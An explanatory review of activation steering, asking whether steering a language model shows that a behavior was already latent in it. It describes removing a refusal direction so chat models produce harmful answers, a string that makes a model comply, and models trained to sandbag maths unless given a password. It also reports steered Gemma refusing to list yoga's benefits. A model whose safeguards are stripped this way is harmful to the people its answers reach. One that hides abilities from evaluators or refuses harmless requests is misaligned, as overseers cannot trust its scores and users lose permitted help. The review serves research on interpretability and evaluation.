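# Single-Direction Steering as a Test of Whether a Behavior Is Already in a Model

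## Activations, directions, steering and fine-tuning

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior without changing its weights, the numbers learned in training. While the model is generating text, the experimenter makes a simple change to the list of numbers it has computed at some intermediate step, then lets the computation continue. By adding or removing one vector, researchers have made models refuse harmless requests, stop refusing harmful ones, take on a personality trait or reason better. Because a single vector seems too small to hold a skill, many of these researchers infer that the behavior was already in the model and that the vector only brought it out.

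The term "steering vector" goes back to *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (Subramani, Suresh and Peters, 2022), which found vectors that made GPT-2 write a chosen sentence. *Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), later retitled *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, computed a vector from one pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Zou and colleagues followed in 2023 with methods for locating concepts such as honesty inside a model. In December 2023, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, often cited as Rimsky and colleagues, 2024) averaged over hundreds of prompt pairs.

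Whether the inference is right matters for safety testing. Developers test a model for dangerous abilities and use a poor score as part of their case for releasing it. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, point out that this reasoning fails if the model has the ability but underperforms on the test. The same problem arises even when the model isn't deliberately hiding the ability. If further training mostly elicits abilities the model already has, a poor score is weak evidence about what someone could later get from it with little effort. If further training mostly teaches new abilities, a poor score is stronger evidence, because someone would have to supply the missing skill. Turner and colleagues suspected an "elicitation overhang", a stock of abilities that nobody yet knows how to bring out, and doubted that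 steering could teach a model a new skill. Many later papers assume that it can't, although Turner and colleagues had not shown this.

### The residual stream, directions and coordinates

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token's vector to another's, and a feedforward part, which works on each token separately. Each part adds its output to the vector rather than replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, the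 model converts the total into probabilities for the next token.

The activation *h* of a token at a given layer is the vector in its residual stream there. It has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Because layers add to the stream, a vector an experimenter adds at one layer stays available to every later layer, unless one of them cancels it.

Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that act on it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so the individual entries of *h* have no special significance. Researchers therefore look for directions. A direction *v* is a vector of length 1. The coordinate of *h* along *v* is a single number, the dot product *v·h*, found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. It is positive if *h* points partly along *v* and negative if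 *h* points partly the other way.

The linear representation hypothesis makes this useful. It holds that concepts such as sentiment or truthfulness correspond to directions, and that the coordinate along a direction gives the strength of the concept. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov et al., 2026) reviews the evidence and does not claim that the hypothesis holds for every concept, layer or model. Steering requires only enough approximately linear structure that moving an activation along a line has a predictable effect.

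### Addition, ablation and setting a value

Three operations recur throughout the literature.

Addition moves the activation a fixed distance α along the direction:

h → h + αv

Directional ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction, so that the coordinate becomes zero:

h → h − (v·h)v

A set-to-reference intervention removes that part too and then writes in a chosen coordinate *t*:

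h → h − (v·h)v + tv

The reference value *t* is usually the model's average coordinate when it displays the wanted behavior. Le and colleagues call the operation reference-grafting, and *Activation Flow* (2026) uses it under the same name. Ablation is the special case where *t* = 0.

A two-dimensional example shows how far the three can differ. Let *v* be the unit vector (0.6, 0.8), α be 5 and *t* be 6. Two tokens with activations (5, 0) and (0, −5) have coordinates 3 and −4 along *v*.

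| Operation | First activation | Its coordinate | Second activation | Its coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 0) | 3 | (0, −5) | −4 |
| Addition, α = 5 | (8, 4) | 8 | (3, −1) | 1 |
| Ablation | (3.2, −2.4) | 0 | (2.4, −1.8) | 0 |
| Set to t = 6 | (6.8, 2.4) | 6 | (6, 3) | 6 |

Adding the same amount to both tokens' coordinates leaves the gap between them unchanged. Suppose the behavior appears only when the coordinate reaches 6. Adding 5 then works on the first token but fails on the second. Adding 10 works on both but pushes the first to 13, and Panickssery and colleagues limited the strength of their vectors because larger multiples made the text worse. Setting the coordinate to 6 works on both tokens without overshooting.

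Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, distinguish "pushing" an activation from "setting" it. Setting it a second time changes nothing. In their tests, mostly on the model Llama 2 7B Chat with traits such as sycophancy, the two methods steered about equally well, so the choice does not always matter in practice.

Ablation sets the coordinate to zero, but zero need not mean that the behavior is absent. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, note that activations typically lie far from the origin and that a network usually has some baseline level of a behavior. They measure the coordinate from a reference point instead. If r⁻ is the average activation on prompts without the behavior and r⁺ the average on prompts with it, then v·r⁻ is the typical coordinate when the behavior is absent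 and v·r⁺ the typical coordinate when it is present. The experimenter can set the coordinate to either value. In the example above, if prompts without the behavior have an average coordinate of −4, ablation moves the second token four units towards the behavior it is supposed to remove.

The formulas also don't specify the layers and tokens at which to intervene. Panickssery and colleagues add their vector at one layer, to every token after the user's prompt. Turner and colleagues add theirs near the start of the text. Le and colleagues set coordinates at every token and at several layers, using a separate direction for each layer. "Single-direction steering" can therefore mean one direction for the whole model or one per layer.

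### Extracted directions and trained vectors

The cheaper way to get a direction is to take a difference in means. Collect activations on a set A of prompts that show the behavior and a set B that do not, average each set, and subtract:

u = mean(A) − mean(B), and v = u / ‖u‖

where ‖u‖ is the length of *u*. Panickssery and colleagues built the two sets from multiple-choice questions. One question tells the model that its makers want it to speak in more slang and asks whether it consents. The two prompts in a pair are identical up to the last token, where one has the letter of the answer that shows the behavior and the other has the opposite letter. The experimenters recorded the activation at that letter in both and averaged the difference over all the pairs. Whatever the paired prompts share cancels out. The procedure only requires running the model, with no training at all.

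The other way is to search for the vector by gradient descent, which is also how the model itself is trained. Subramani and colleagues added a random vector to the activations of the smallest GPT-2 and measured the probability the model gave to a target sentence. They then repeatedly adjusted the vector to raise that probability, without changing the model's weights. When they added the vector in the middle layers (6 or 7 of 12), GPT-2 reproduced sentences of up to 128 tokens almost perfectly, scoring above 99 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap that runs to 100. The score was 34 when they added the vector at the very first stage and 7 when they added it at the very last.

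Subramani and colleagues describe "extracting" these vectors, on the hypothesis that the information needed to produce the sentence is "already encoded within the model". But an optimizer found a separate vector for each sentence, and up to 768 freely chosen numbers can hold a lot of information. They argue against plain memorization, partly because vectors halfway between two solutions still produce meaningful text. This shows that the output depends much on the model's knowledge of English, but not how much of the information about a particular sentence came from the vector.

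Their vectors are trained vectors, not extracted directions, which are computed from activations. The difference affects whether successful steering is evidence that a behavior was already in the model. An extracted direction is a contrast between states the model already enters on ordinary text, whereas a trained vector can be any vector that improves the score.

Trained and extracted vectors can also point in quite different directions. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained vectors that made the model Gemma 3 12B treat a meaningless codename as a mathematical function. The obvious extracted vector is the average activation on the function's real name minus the average activation on the codename. The trained vectors had very low cosine similarity (1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones) with this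 extracted vector, and low similarity with each other when training started from different random seeds. A trained vector that works is therefore one of several solutions, and its success does not identify the direction that the model itself uses.

When an extracted vector fails, a different vector may still work. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) compared extracted and fitted vectors in an image generator that further training had made better at rendering text. Vectors averaged from the activation changes recovered 21.5% of the improvement, while vectors fitted by gradient descent recovered 94.4%.

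### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a body of text, which for the leading models contains tens of trillions of tokens, according to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably behave as an assistant. Post-training turns it into one using much smaller and narrower datasets. This stage includes supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own answers and training makes those that receive high rewards more likely. Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model, and full fine-tuning can change every weight.

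Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheaper form. Much of a transformer consists of weight matrices, which multiply an input vector *z* to give an output *Wz*. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, keep each original matrix W₀ frozen and train a correction to it:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ is a *d* × *k* matrix, then B is *d* × *r* and A is *r* × *k*, where the rank *r* is small. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unaltered model. In GPT-3, the residual stream has 12,288 entries, and a 12,288 × 12,288 matrix holds about 151 million weights. A rank-1 correction to that matrix has 24,576 weights, and a steering vector at one layer has 12,288 entries.

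Numbers of parameters aside, the two differ in how they depend on the input. A steering vector adds αv to every activation, whatever the prompt. A weight change ΔW gives

(W₀ + ΔW)z = W₀z + ΔWz

and the extra term ΔWz contains *z*, so each token in each prompt gets its own shift. At rank 1 the correction is a column *b* times a row *a*, and the extra term becomes (a·z)b. Meral and colleagues describe this as a steering vector with an input-dependent weight: the direction *b* is always the same, and the number *a·z* decides how far to move along it.

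Suppose b = (0.6, 0.8) and a = (1, 0.4), and the inputs are the two vectors from the earlier example. For (5, 0), the weight is 5 and the shift is (3, 4), the same as with addition. For (0, −5), the weight is −2 and the shift is (−1.2, −1.6), in the opposite direction. Higher-rank LoRA adds several such terms. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) interprets the rows of A as detectors for patterns in the input and the columns of B as the steering directions that those detectors switch on.

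Many layers compute *Wz* plus a constant vector, the bias. *Why Steering Works* (2026) compares the methods by which of these parts they change. Ordinary fine-tuning changes both the matrix and the bias, LoRA changes the matrix, and steering by addition changes only the bias. Training a steering vector is therefore similar to BitFit, a fine-tuning method that trains only biases. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) makes this comparison and notes that BitFit usually adds its vector before a layer's output joins the residual stream, while steering usually adds it after. So a trained steering vector is itself a very small fine-tune, and steering and fine-tuning overlap more than their names suggest.

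Ablation and set-to-reference interventions move an activation by an amount that depends on the activation itself, unlike constant shifts. Setting the coordinate to *t* moves the activation *h* by (t − v·h)v. In the table above, this moved the first token by 3 and the second by 10. Algebraically, this is a rank-1 matrix change plus a constant, though the experimenter fixes the matrix part by choosing *v*.

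A constant shift can still have different effects on different prompts, because the later layers combine it with the rest of the stream. Wang and colleagues trained a vector on a task where the model should pick risky options if a trigger phrase was present and safe ones otherwise. Although they added the same vector to the last token every time, the steered model followed the trigger almost without error on new prompts of the same kind. They tentatively suggest that the vector changes what the last token's attention picks up, so that it uses the trigger when there is one. If so, the conditional part of the behavior comes from the frozen model.

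A LoRA can shift every input differently, but training may produce one that shifts them all along nearly the same line. Wang and colleagues trained a rank-64 LoRA at a single layer and examined the vectors it added to 20 tokens from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. On most tasks, nearly all of these vectors lay along one line. Their size and sign could still vary, as in a rank-1 LoRA, so the shift was not quite constant. When they replaced the LoRA with one fixed vector along that line, the model kept part of the learned behavior on the codename task, though less reliably.

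*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives a general equivalence between small weight updates and activation interventions. The equivalence holds to first order, meaning that it ignores effects that grow with the square of the change or faster. It may fail for large updates, so experiments are needed to determine how much of a real fine-tune a fixed vector can replace.

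## The proposed definition and the arguments about it

Researchers who steer a model and conclude that a behavior was already in it rely on a definition they rarely write down. One possible version is that a behavior B is latent in a model M if some vector *v*, applied at some layer and strength, makes M show B at a set rate on held-out inputs while its text stays coherent.

More formally, let M(x; ℓ, αv) be the text that M produces on input *x* when an experimenter adds αv to its activations at layer ℓ. B is latent in M if there are *v*, ℓ and α for which

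P[M(x; ℓ, αv) shows B] ≥ ρ and P[M(x; ℓ, αv) is coherent] ≥ κ

Here *x* comes from a set of inputs not used to find *v*, and ρ and κ are thresholds. Without *v*, M must show B much less often than ρ, since otherwise B would not be latent.

### What the definition leaves open

The definition places no limit on where *v* comes from. It can be an extracted direction or a trained vector, and one example can be enough to find it. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* describes vectors optimized on one target text that also worked on many other inputs, where they controlled behaviors such as refusal and making up information. Andrew Mack, who works on finding hidden behaviors in models, uses no target. He trains *v* only to change the activations of a later layer as much as possible, then looks at what the steered model does. If B turns up this way,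 that is better evidence that it was already in M, because *v* was not trained to produce B.

The rate ρ matters because steering works unevenly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes steering as effective on average but unreliable for many behaviors, with effects that vary from input to input. A vector that produces B on 60% of inputs makes it latent at ρ = 0.5 but not at ρ = 0.9. The choice of held-out inputs also matters, because a test whose inputs all resemble the training inputs would miss effects that appear only in other contexts. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) gives an example of a small network in which an intervention has no visible effect in one context and flips the output in another.

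A larger α can produce more behaviors but damages the text, so in practice κ limits the size of the shift. The number of layers to steer is also a choice. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate vector for every layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and a residual stream with 4,096 entries, an optimizer can then adjust 131,072 numbers instead of 4,096.

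Turner and colleagues found that random vectors of the same length as their steering vectors had little effect on what the model wrote. So not just any disturbance to the model produces B. But an optimizer could still have put part of what B requires into *v*. If random vectors did produce B, that would be much stronger evidence that B was already in the model, because random vectors contain no information about B.

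### Represented, reachable and cheap

Discussions of steering often run together three claims: that M represents B, that steering can reach B, and that B would be cheap to bring out. A toy network from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, shows that representing something and being able to reach it are different. The network takes a number *x*, computes three hidden values

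(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)

and outputs 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃, which equals *x*. The value h₁ is a perfect record of the input, but changing it does nothing to the output. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction causally disconnected. The value h₂ is always 0, so it records nothing, yet adding 1 to it raises the output by 2. They call it dormant. Only h₃ carries the input to the output.

Real models also contain information they don't use. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) cites work on GPT-2 XL in which activations that correlated strongly with a concept had little or no effect on tasks involving it.

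The test also doesn't measure how much effort it takes to bring out a behavior. The vectors of Sinii and colleagues are tiny compared with the model, but finding them took reinforcement learning on thousands of mathematics problems. A customer who can only send prompts can't add a vector, but a short prompt may bring out a behavior that no single vector produces.

### The argument from a fixed vector

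The main argument for the definition is that *v* is the same for every input. Suppose a vector improves a model's score on new multiplication problems. The experimenter fixed *v* before giving the model 47 × 86, and *v* does not contain the answer, 4,042. The same *v* is used for 31 × 59, so any difference between the two answers must come from how the frozen model processes the two prompts.

This is a good argument for skills whose output depends on the input, but it doesn't help with behaviors that consist of fixed content, such as the sentences that Subramani and colleagues made GPT-2 reproduce. Even for a skill, *v* could supply something that every input needs, such as a missing fact or a preference for one procedure over another. The argument also shows only that the frozen weights can do the input-specific work once *v* is added, not that they ever do it on ordinary text.

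Sinii and colleagues take the argument furthest. Their steering vectors came close to full fine-tuning on mathematics benchmarks. They adopt the "working assumption" that steering can strengthen features the network already has but can't create new ones. Given this assumption, they conclude that the reasoning skills were already in the base models, and call their results "direct evidence for that view".

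Whether this argument is circular depends on what "that view" refers to. If it is the view that the base models already had the skills, the argument is valid. Since a vector produced the skill and vectors can only amplify what is already there, the skill was there. The experiment provides evidence because the training could have failed. But if "that view" is the working assumption that vectors can only amplify what is already there, the argument is circular. Successful steering can't support that assumption, because vectors that could also teach new skills would succeed at least as often.

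Support for the assumption therefore has to come from elsewhere, and Sinii and colleagues offer little. They note that researchers typically interpret steering vectors as amplifiers, citing Turner and colleagues and Panickssery and colleagues, but those papers used extracted directions, whereas Sinii and colleagues trained their vectors. They also don't treat failures as a test. Where steering fell short of full fine-tuning, the base model may have lacked part of the skill. They instead attribute the shortfall to steering's lack of the finer control that LoRA allows, since LoRA closed most of the gaps. They may be right, but then neither success nor failure counts against the assumption, and testing it requires a skill that the model is known to lack.

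Ostermann and colleagues don't share the assumption. They treat steering, like fine-tuning and prompting, as a way of adapting a model, and write that it can induce new behaviors. "New" could mean only that the model had not shown the behavior before, in which case the behavior may still have been latent.

### Does the model need to show the behavior first?

Computing an extracted direction requires text that shows B. If the model wrote that text in response to a prompt, the experimenter already knew the model could do B, so steering adds little evidence.

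The best reply is that processing an example of B differs from producing one. Panickssery and colleagues supplied the answer letter in each prompt, so the model never had to choose it. Even when some prompt does bring out B, a vector can show that B extends to inputs where the model would not otherwise produce it.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering and prompting also reach different internal states. A model with a limited context window accepts finitely many prompts, so prompts can produce only finitely many activations in a continuous space. Shifting one of those activations by a vector gives, with probability 1, a point that no prompt produces. This holds for both random vectors and differences in means. A specially chosen vector could force a match at one token, but the states would still differ at the next with probability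 1. Mishra and colleagues also searched for prompts that reproduced steered activations in three models and found none.

The theorem concerns whether a prompt can produce exactly the same activations as steering, so it applies even to a shift too small to change a single word of the output. It leaves open how close a prompt could come, and whether a prompt could lead to the same text through different activations. Mishra and colleagues are right to warn that a successful steering attack does not show that users with only prompt access could do the same. But they have not shown that prompts usually cannot produce the behaviors that steering can.

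### Optimized vectors

Trained vectors don't require examples from the model itself, but they make "some vector exists" a weak condition. An optimizer that can adjust thousands of numbers may find a vector that produces a behavior the model has no particular disposition towards. In online discussion of Mack's method, one researcher noted that optimizing the vectors fed into a network can make even an untrained network output a chosen fact. Output produced this way is therefore not evidence that the network knows the fact.

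An experiment by Makelov and colleagues raises the same problem. They optimized a direction for one pair of facts at a time, for example to make GPT-2 XL say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Wu and colleagues object that a direction trained on one pair may only produce that pair's answer. They propose training on many examples and testing on others, as the definition's held-out clause requires.

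Testing on held-out inputs can rule out a vector that encodes memorized answers, but not one that supplies something useful to all inputs. An untargeted search, which does not reward correct answers, gives better evidence against the second possibility. Mack reports that a vector found this way raised DeepSeek-Math-7B's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 3% to 23%. The model had been trained to perform poorly unless the prompt contained a password. Even if Mack picked the vector by its score from 512 candidates, that choice would add at most 9 bits of information about the task, which is far too little to teach the model mathematics.

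### Dormant pathways

A vector may also work by pushing the model into states that it never enters on its own. In the toy network, inputs of 1 and 5 give the hidden values (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the disconnected h₁ with the dormant h₂. Setting the first run's coordinate along this direction to its value in the second run, an operation called activation patching, changes the first run's hidden values to (3, 2, 1). Because the runs differ in h₁, the patch raises h₂ from 0 to 2, and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The value that normally carries the input, h₃, is still 1.

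Makelov and colleagues then looked for this in GPT-2 Small, using sentences in which John and Mary go out and John gives something to someone, where the right completion is "Mary". They optimized directions that would make the model behave as if the names had appeared in the opposite order. One direction was in the hidden activations of the feedforward part of layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute very little to the task. Another was in the residual stream after that layer. The table gives the average reduction in the model's preference for the right name, measured in log-odds. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

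| Location | Patch along the direction | Patch without its disconnected part | Patch the whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward part, layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the feedforward part, most of the effect depended on a component that later computation does not use, as in the toy network. When Makelov and colleagues replaced this part's weights with random numbers, they still found a direction with an even stronger effect. Random weights contain no learned information about names, so a direction can have an effect without representing anything the model has learned.

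Results were much better in the residual stream, where most steering acts. Everything that earlier layers contribute at a token passes through it, so no earlier component can bypass the patch. Every direction in the residual stream affects at least one later component, so "disconnected" here means having no effect on the three attention heads that matter most for this task.

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and regard these effects as facts about how networks represent things. They argue that even h₃, the direction that does carry the input, fails the test of removing the disconnected part. Patching along the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. But h₃ fails only because the remainder is left at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as the definition of a direction requires, gives hidden values of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5.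 h₃ then passes, although Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would strengthen their point. The illusory direction also passes after the same rescaling, so the test doesn't distinguish the two directions in this toy network.

Their objection to the GPT-2 result is stronger. The feedforward direction changed only 4.2% of the model's answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Log-odds can fall by half without changing any answer, for instance when a probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component responsible for half the shift is important even if it can't change the answer alone.

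Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how readily optimizers find dormant pathways by planting them in four models, including GPT-2 Small and Qwen2.5-7B. These pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models' answers did not change. Liu and Chen then trained directions to change whether a model continued a sentence with "he" or "she". When a planted pathway drove individual units outside their normal range, it supplied more than half of the margin in 81–100% of the successful interventions.

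Such shortcuts seem rare in some ordinary models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on units being outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successful interventions on a grammar task did so when the researchers barred the search from the directions that normally carry the information. These figures could be too low, because the method is unreliable at detecting pathways that keep every unit within its normal range.

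Keeping the steered activation close to natural ones does not reliably prevent steering from working through planted pathways. On the pronoun task, interventions that worked through planted pathways tended to be closer to natural activations at the point of intervention than those that worked normally. In GPT-2, penalizing unnatural activity further downstream while training the direction cut the share of successes that depended on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%.

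How much this matters depends on what the definition is for. A dormant pathway is part of the frozen weights and can be used without further learning, so the behavior should count if an evaluator wants to know what someone with access to the weights could make the model do. If the evaluator wants to know what the model has learned, the behavior should not be counted, at least without evidence that the same computation occurs on ordinary inputs.

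### Knowledge that no single direction can reach

The objections so far concern cases where steering succeeds too easily, but steering can also fail when the model already has the ability. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) criticize an earlier proposal that counted knowledge as superficial only if training the model's final linear layer could bring it out. They see no reason to restrict superficial knowledge to what a model encodes linearly. The same criticism applies to a definition that permits only one fixed shift, because a behavior might require shifting the activations of different tokens in different directions. A LoRA can do this, but a single steering vector can't.

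Defenders of steering can answer that a linear shift can have nonlinear effects, because every later layer transforms them. This makes the definition less restrictive than it looks, though a suitable vector may not exist for every ability. Failed steering is therefore only weak evidence that a behavior isn't latent, although successful steering can be evidence that it is.

### Removing and adding

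The definition mentions only addition, but many steering experiments use ablation, which supports a different conclusion. If B appears when an experimenter removes a direction, something along that direction was suppressing B, and the rest of the model can already produce it. If B appears when the experimenter adds a vector *v*, the model may already have been able to produce B but had nothing in the input to trigger it, or *v* may have supplied part of B. Ablation is usually the stronger evidence because it seems less likely to add anything from outside the model.

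It does not rule that out entirely. When the toy network runs on 1 again, ablating the direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (0.5, 0.5, 1) and doubles the output to 2. Removing this mixture of h₁ and h₂ turns on h₂, which was at zero. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found that subtracting a multiple of an activation's component along a direction could often reproduce an edit that replaces a fact with a false one. The effect almost disappeared when they left out the disconnected part of the direction.

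So before concluding that a behavior B was suppressed, an experimenter should check that the model uses the direction on ordinary inputs. If it does, restoring the coordinate to its usual value should make B disappear again, and the coordinate should be higher on inputs where the model withholds B than on inputs where it shows B. The choice of baseline also matters, because Marshall and colleagues warn that a coordinate of zero may not mean that what the direction represents is absent.

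### Rival definitions

Steering is one of several ways to make "already in the model" precise. Much of the discussion concerns the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that models learn almost everything in pretraining and that post-training only draws it out. Vergara-Browne and colleagues group the evidence by whether researchers trained a model on a few examples, changed only a few of its parameters, or left its weights frozen and changed only how it runs, as with a prompt or a steering vector. They propose treating all of these methods as programs and comparing them by the length of the shortest program that makes the model reach a given score.

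| Definition | B is latent in M if | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | a fixed vector produces B | an optimized vector may supply part of B |
| Prompting | a prompt produces B | the prompt may contain the answer, or nobody may know the right prompt |
| Few examples | fine-tuning on a small dataset produces B | the examples contain information, and "few" depends on the score wanted |
| Short programs | a program of at most *b* bits, with access to M, reaches score δ | nobody can compute the shortest length, and *b* and δ are arbitrary |

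The dependence on the score has caused disagreement. Critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis observed that performance often keeps improving well beyond the first few examples, and concluded that the hypothesis is incomplete. Vergara-Browne and colleagues respond by making the score part of the definition. A model is (*b*, δ)-adaptable to a task if a program of at most *b* bits can reach score δ. A model may need only a few bits to reach a fair score but far more to reach a near-perfect one. They see no principled way to choose one pair of values, so they study the whole trade-off between program length and score.

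The definitions can also classify the same task differently. Suppose the task is to recite a particular string of 1,000 random digits that M has never seen. A prompt that contains the string and asks M to repeat it will work, so the string is latent by the prompting definition. An optimized vector might work too. But the shortest program that produces the string is about 3,322 bits long with or without access to M. By contrast, a program that solves most grade-school math word problems would presumably be very long without a model, but can be short with access to a capable one. Comparing program lengths with and without the model therefore distinguishes the two tasks in a way that success with a prompt or a vector alone does not.

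## Refusal and personality traits as directions computed from a model's own activations

Extracted directions are a fairer test of the definition than trained vectors, because nobody optimizes them to produce the behavior. The best-known one is for refusal. Developers fine-tune chat models to answer ordinary requests and decline harmful ones. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) compared the models' activations on the two kinds of request and found a direction that could turn refusal off or on.

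### A direction for refusal

The study covers 13 openly available chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations at the tokens that the chat format inserts between the instruction and the reply. These tokens are the same in every prompt, so differences between their activations must come from the instruction. At each layer and each of these tokens, the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless instructions gives a candidate vector.

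A model with 32 layers and five such tokens would have 160 candidates. Arditi and colleagues tested each model's candidates on 32 more instructions of each kind and kept the one that worked best. It had to reduce refusal when ablated, cause refusal when added, and otherwise change the model's behavior little. The target behavior therefore partly influenced the result, but a choice among 160 candidates conveys at most 7.3 bits of information.

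They then tested the chosen direction on new instructions. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Ablating the direction at every layer and token reduced the refusals, and a separate safety classifier found harmful material in the answers. Adding the direction to the activations at a single layer increased refusals on 100 harmless requests, which the models normally answer. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list three benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful" and might strain the body. The direction contained nothing about yoga, so this reason came from the frozen model.

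Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal. As is usual, the ablation result is the stronger evidence of latent behavior, because ablation brought out answers that the models normally withhold. Addition only extended refusal to requests the models would otherwise answer.

Arditi and colleagues also have some evidence that Qwen 1.8B uses the direction on ordinary inputs. At the last token of the prompt, activations aligned strongly with the refusal direction on 128 harmful instructions and much less on 128 harmless ones. Appending random text to the harmful instructions barely changed the alignment, but appending a string known to make the model comply reduced it to about the level of harmless instructions. So alignment tracked whether the model refused, at least for this one string in this one model.

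### Refusal or harmfulness?

Arditi and colleagues named the direction for its effect and left open whether it represents refusal, harm, danger or something without a simple name. Their method couldn't settle this, because the models refused nearly all of the harmful instructions and hardly any of the harmless ones, and subtracting the average activations for the two sets captures everything that differs between them. Gemma's answer about yoga could come from a push towards "refuse" or towards "this is harmful".

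The experiment with the appended string seems to support the refusal interpretation, since the alignment fell while the request remained just as harmful. But Arditi and colleagues also found that the eight attention heads that contribute most to the direction had shifted their attention from the instruction to the appended string. The alignment may therefore have fallen because the model processed less of the harmful content.

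To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied harmful instructions that a model mistakenly accepts and harmless ones that it mistakenly refuses. Activations at the last token of the instruction grouped by harmfulness, so a harmful instruction that the model went on to accept still resembled the harmful instructions it refused. Activations at the last token of the whole prompt, after the chat format's own tokens, grouped by whether the model was about to accept or refuse, and the same instruction now resembled the harmless ones it accepted. Arditi and colleagues had taken all their candidate directions from the tokens after the instruction.

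Zhao and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction from the earlier token. Adding either this direction or the refusal direction makes models refuse harmless requests, so they couldn't distinguish the two by refusal rates. They therefore added a question to each request, asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, the unsteered model answered "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

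The result for the harmfulness direction is good evidence, because a direction that only pushed the model to refuse would not have produced "Certainly". The result for the refusal direction is weaker, because "No" is both the right answer for a harmless request and a typical way to begin a refusal. The refusal direction might favor "No" even if it had also changed the model's assessment of the request. A commenter on *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers' LessWrong forum post about the work, raised the related objection that answering "No" to a question is not refusing to answer it. The researchers replied that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional label, and that the direction seems to carry signals for producing typical refusal words. They had not established whether models also represent the more abstract idea of declining.

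Zhao and colleagues also examined models further fine-tuned to accept harmful instructions. The fine-tuning hardly affected the models' internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests. A model can therefore still represent a request as harmful after it has stopped refusing such requests, much like the toy network in which a value recorded the input without affecting the output.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

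Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm, such as when a request is incomplete, needs an ability the model lacks or assumes that the model has a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, unqualified professional advice, unanswerable questions and harmless requests that sound dangerous. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. Directions for safety-related refusals were more similar to each other than to those for incomplete or impossible requests.

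Adding any of them nevertheless had much the same effect. Joad and colleagues used 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, chosen so that the unsteered model refused exactly half of each group. With steering, Gemma refused 92–100% of the harmful prompts and 93–100% of the harmless ones, depending on the direction. The share of correct decisions stayed close to half, so steering made the model refuse more without making it better at telling which requests to refuse.

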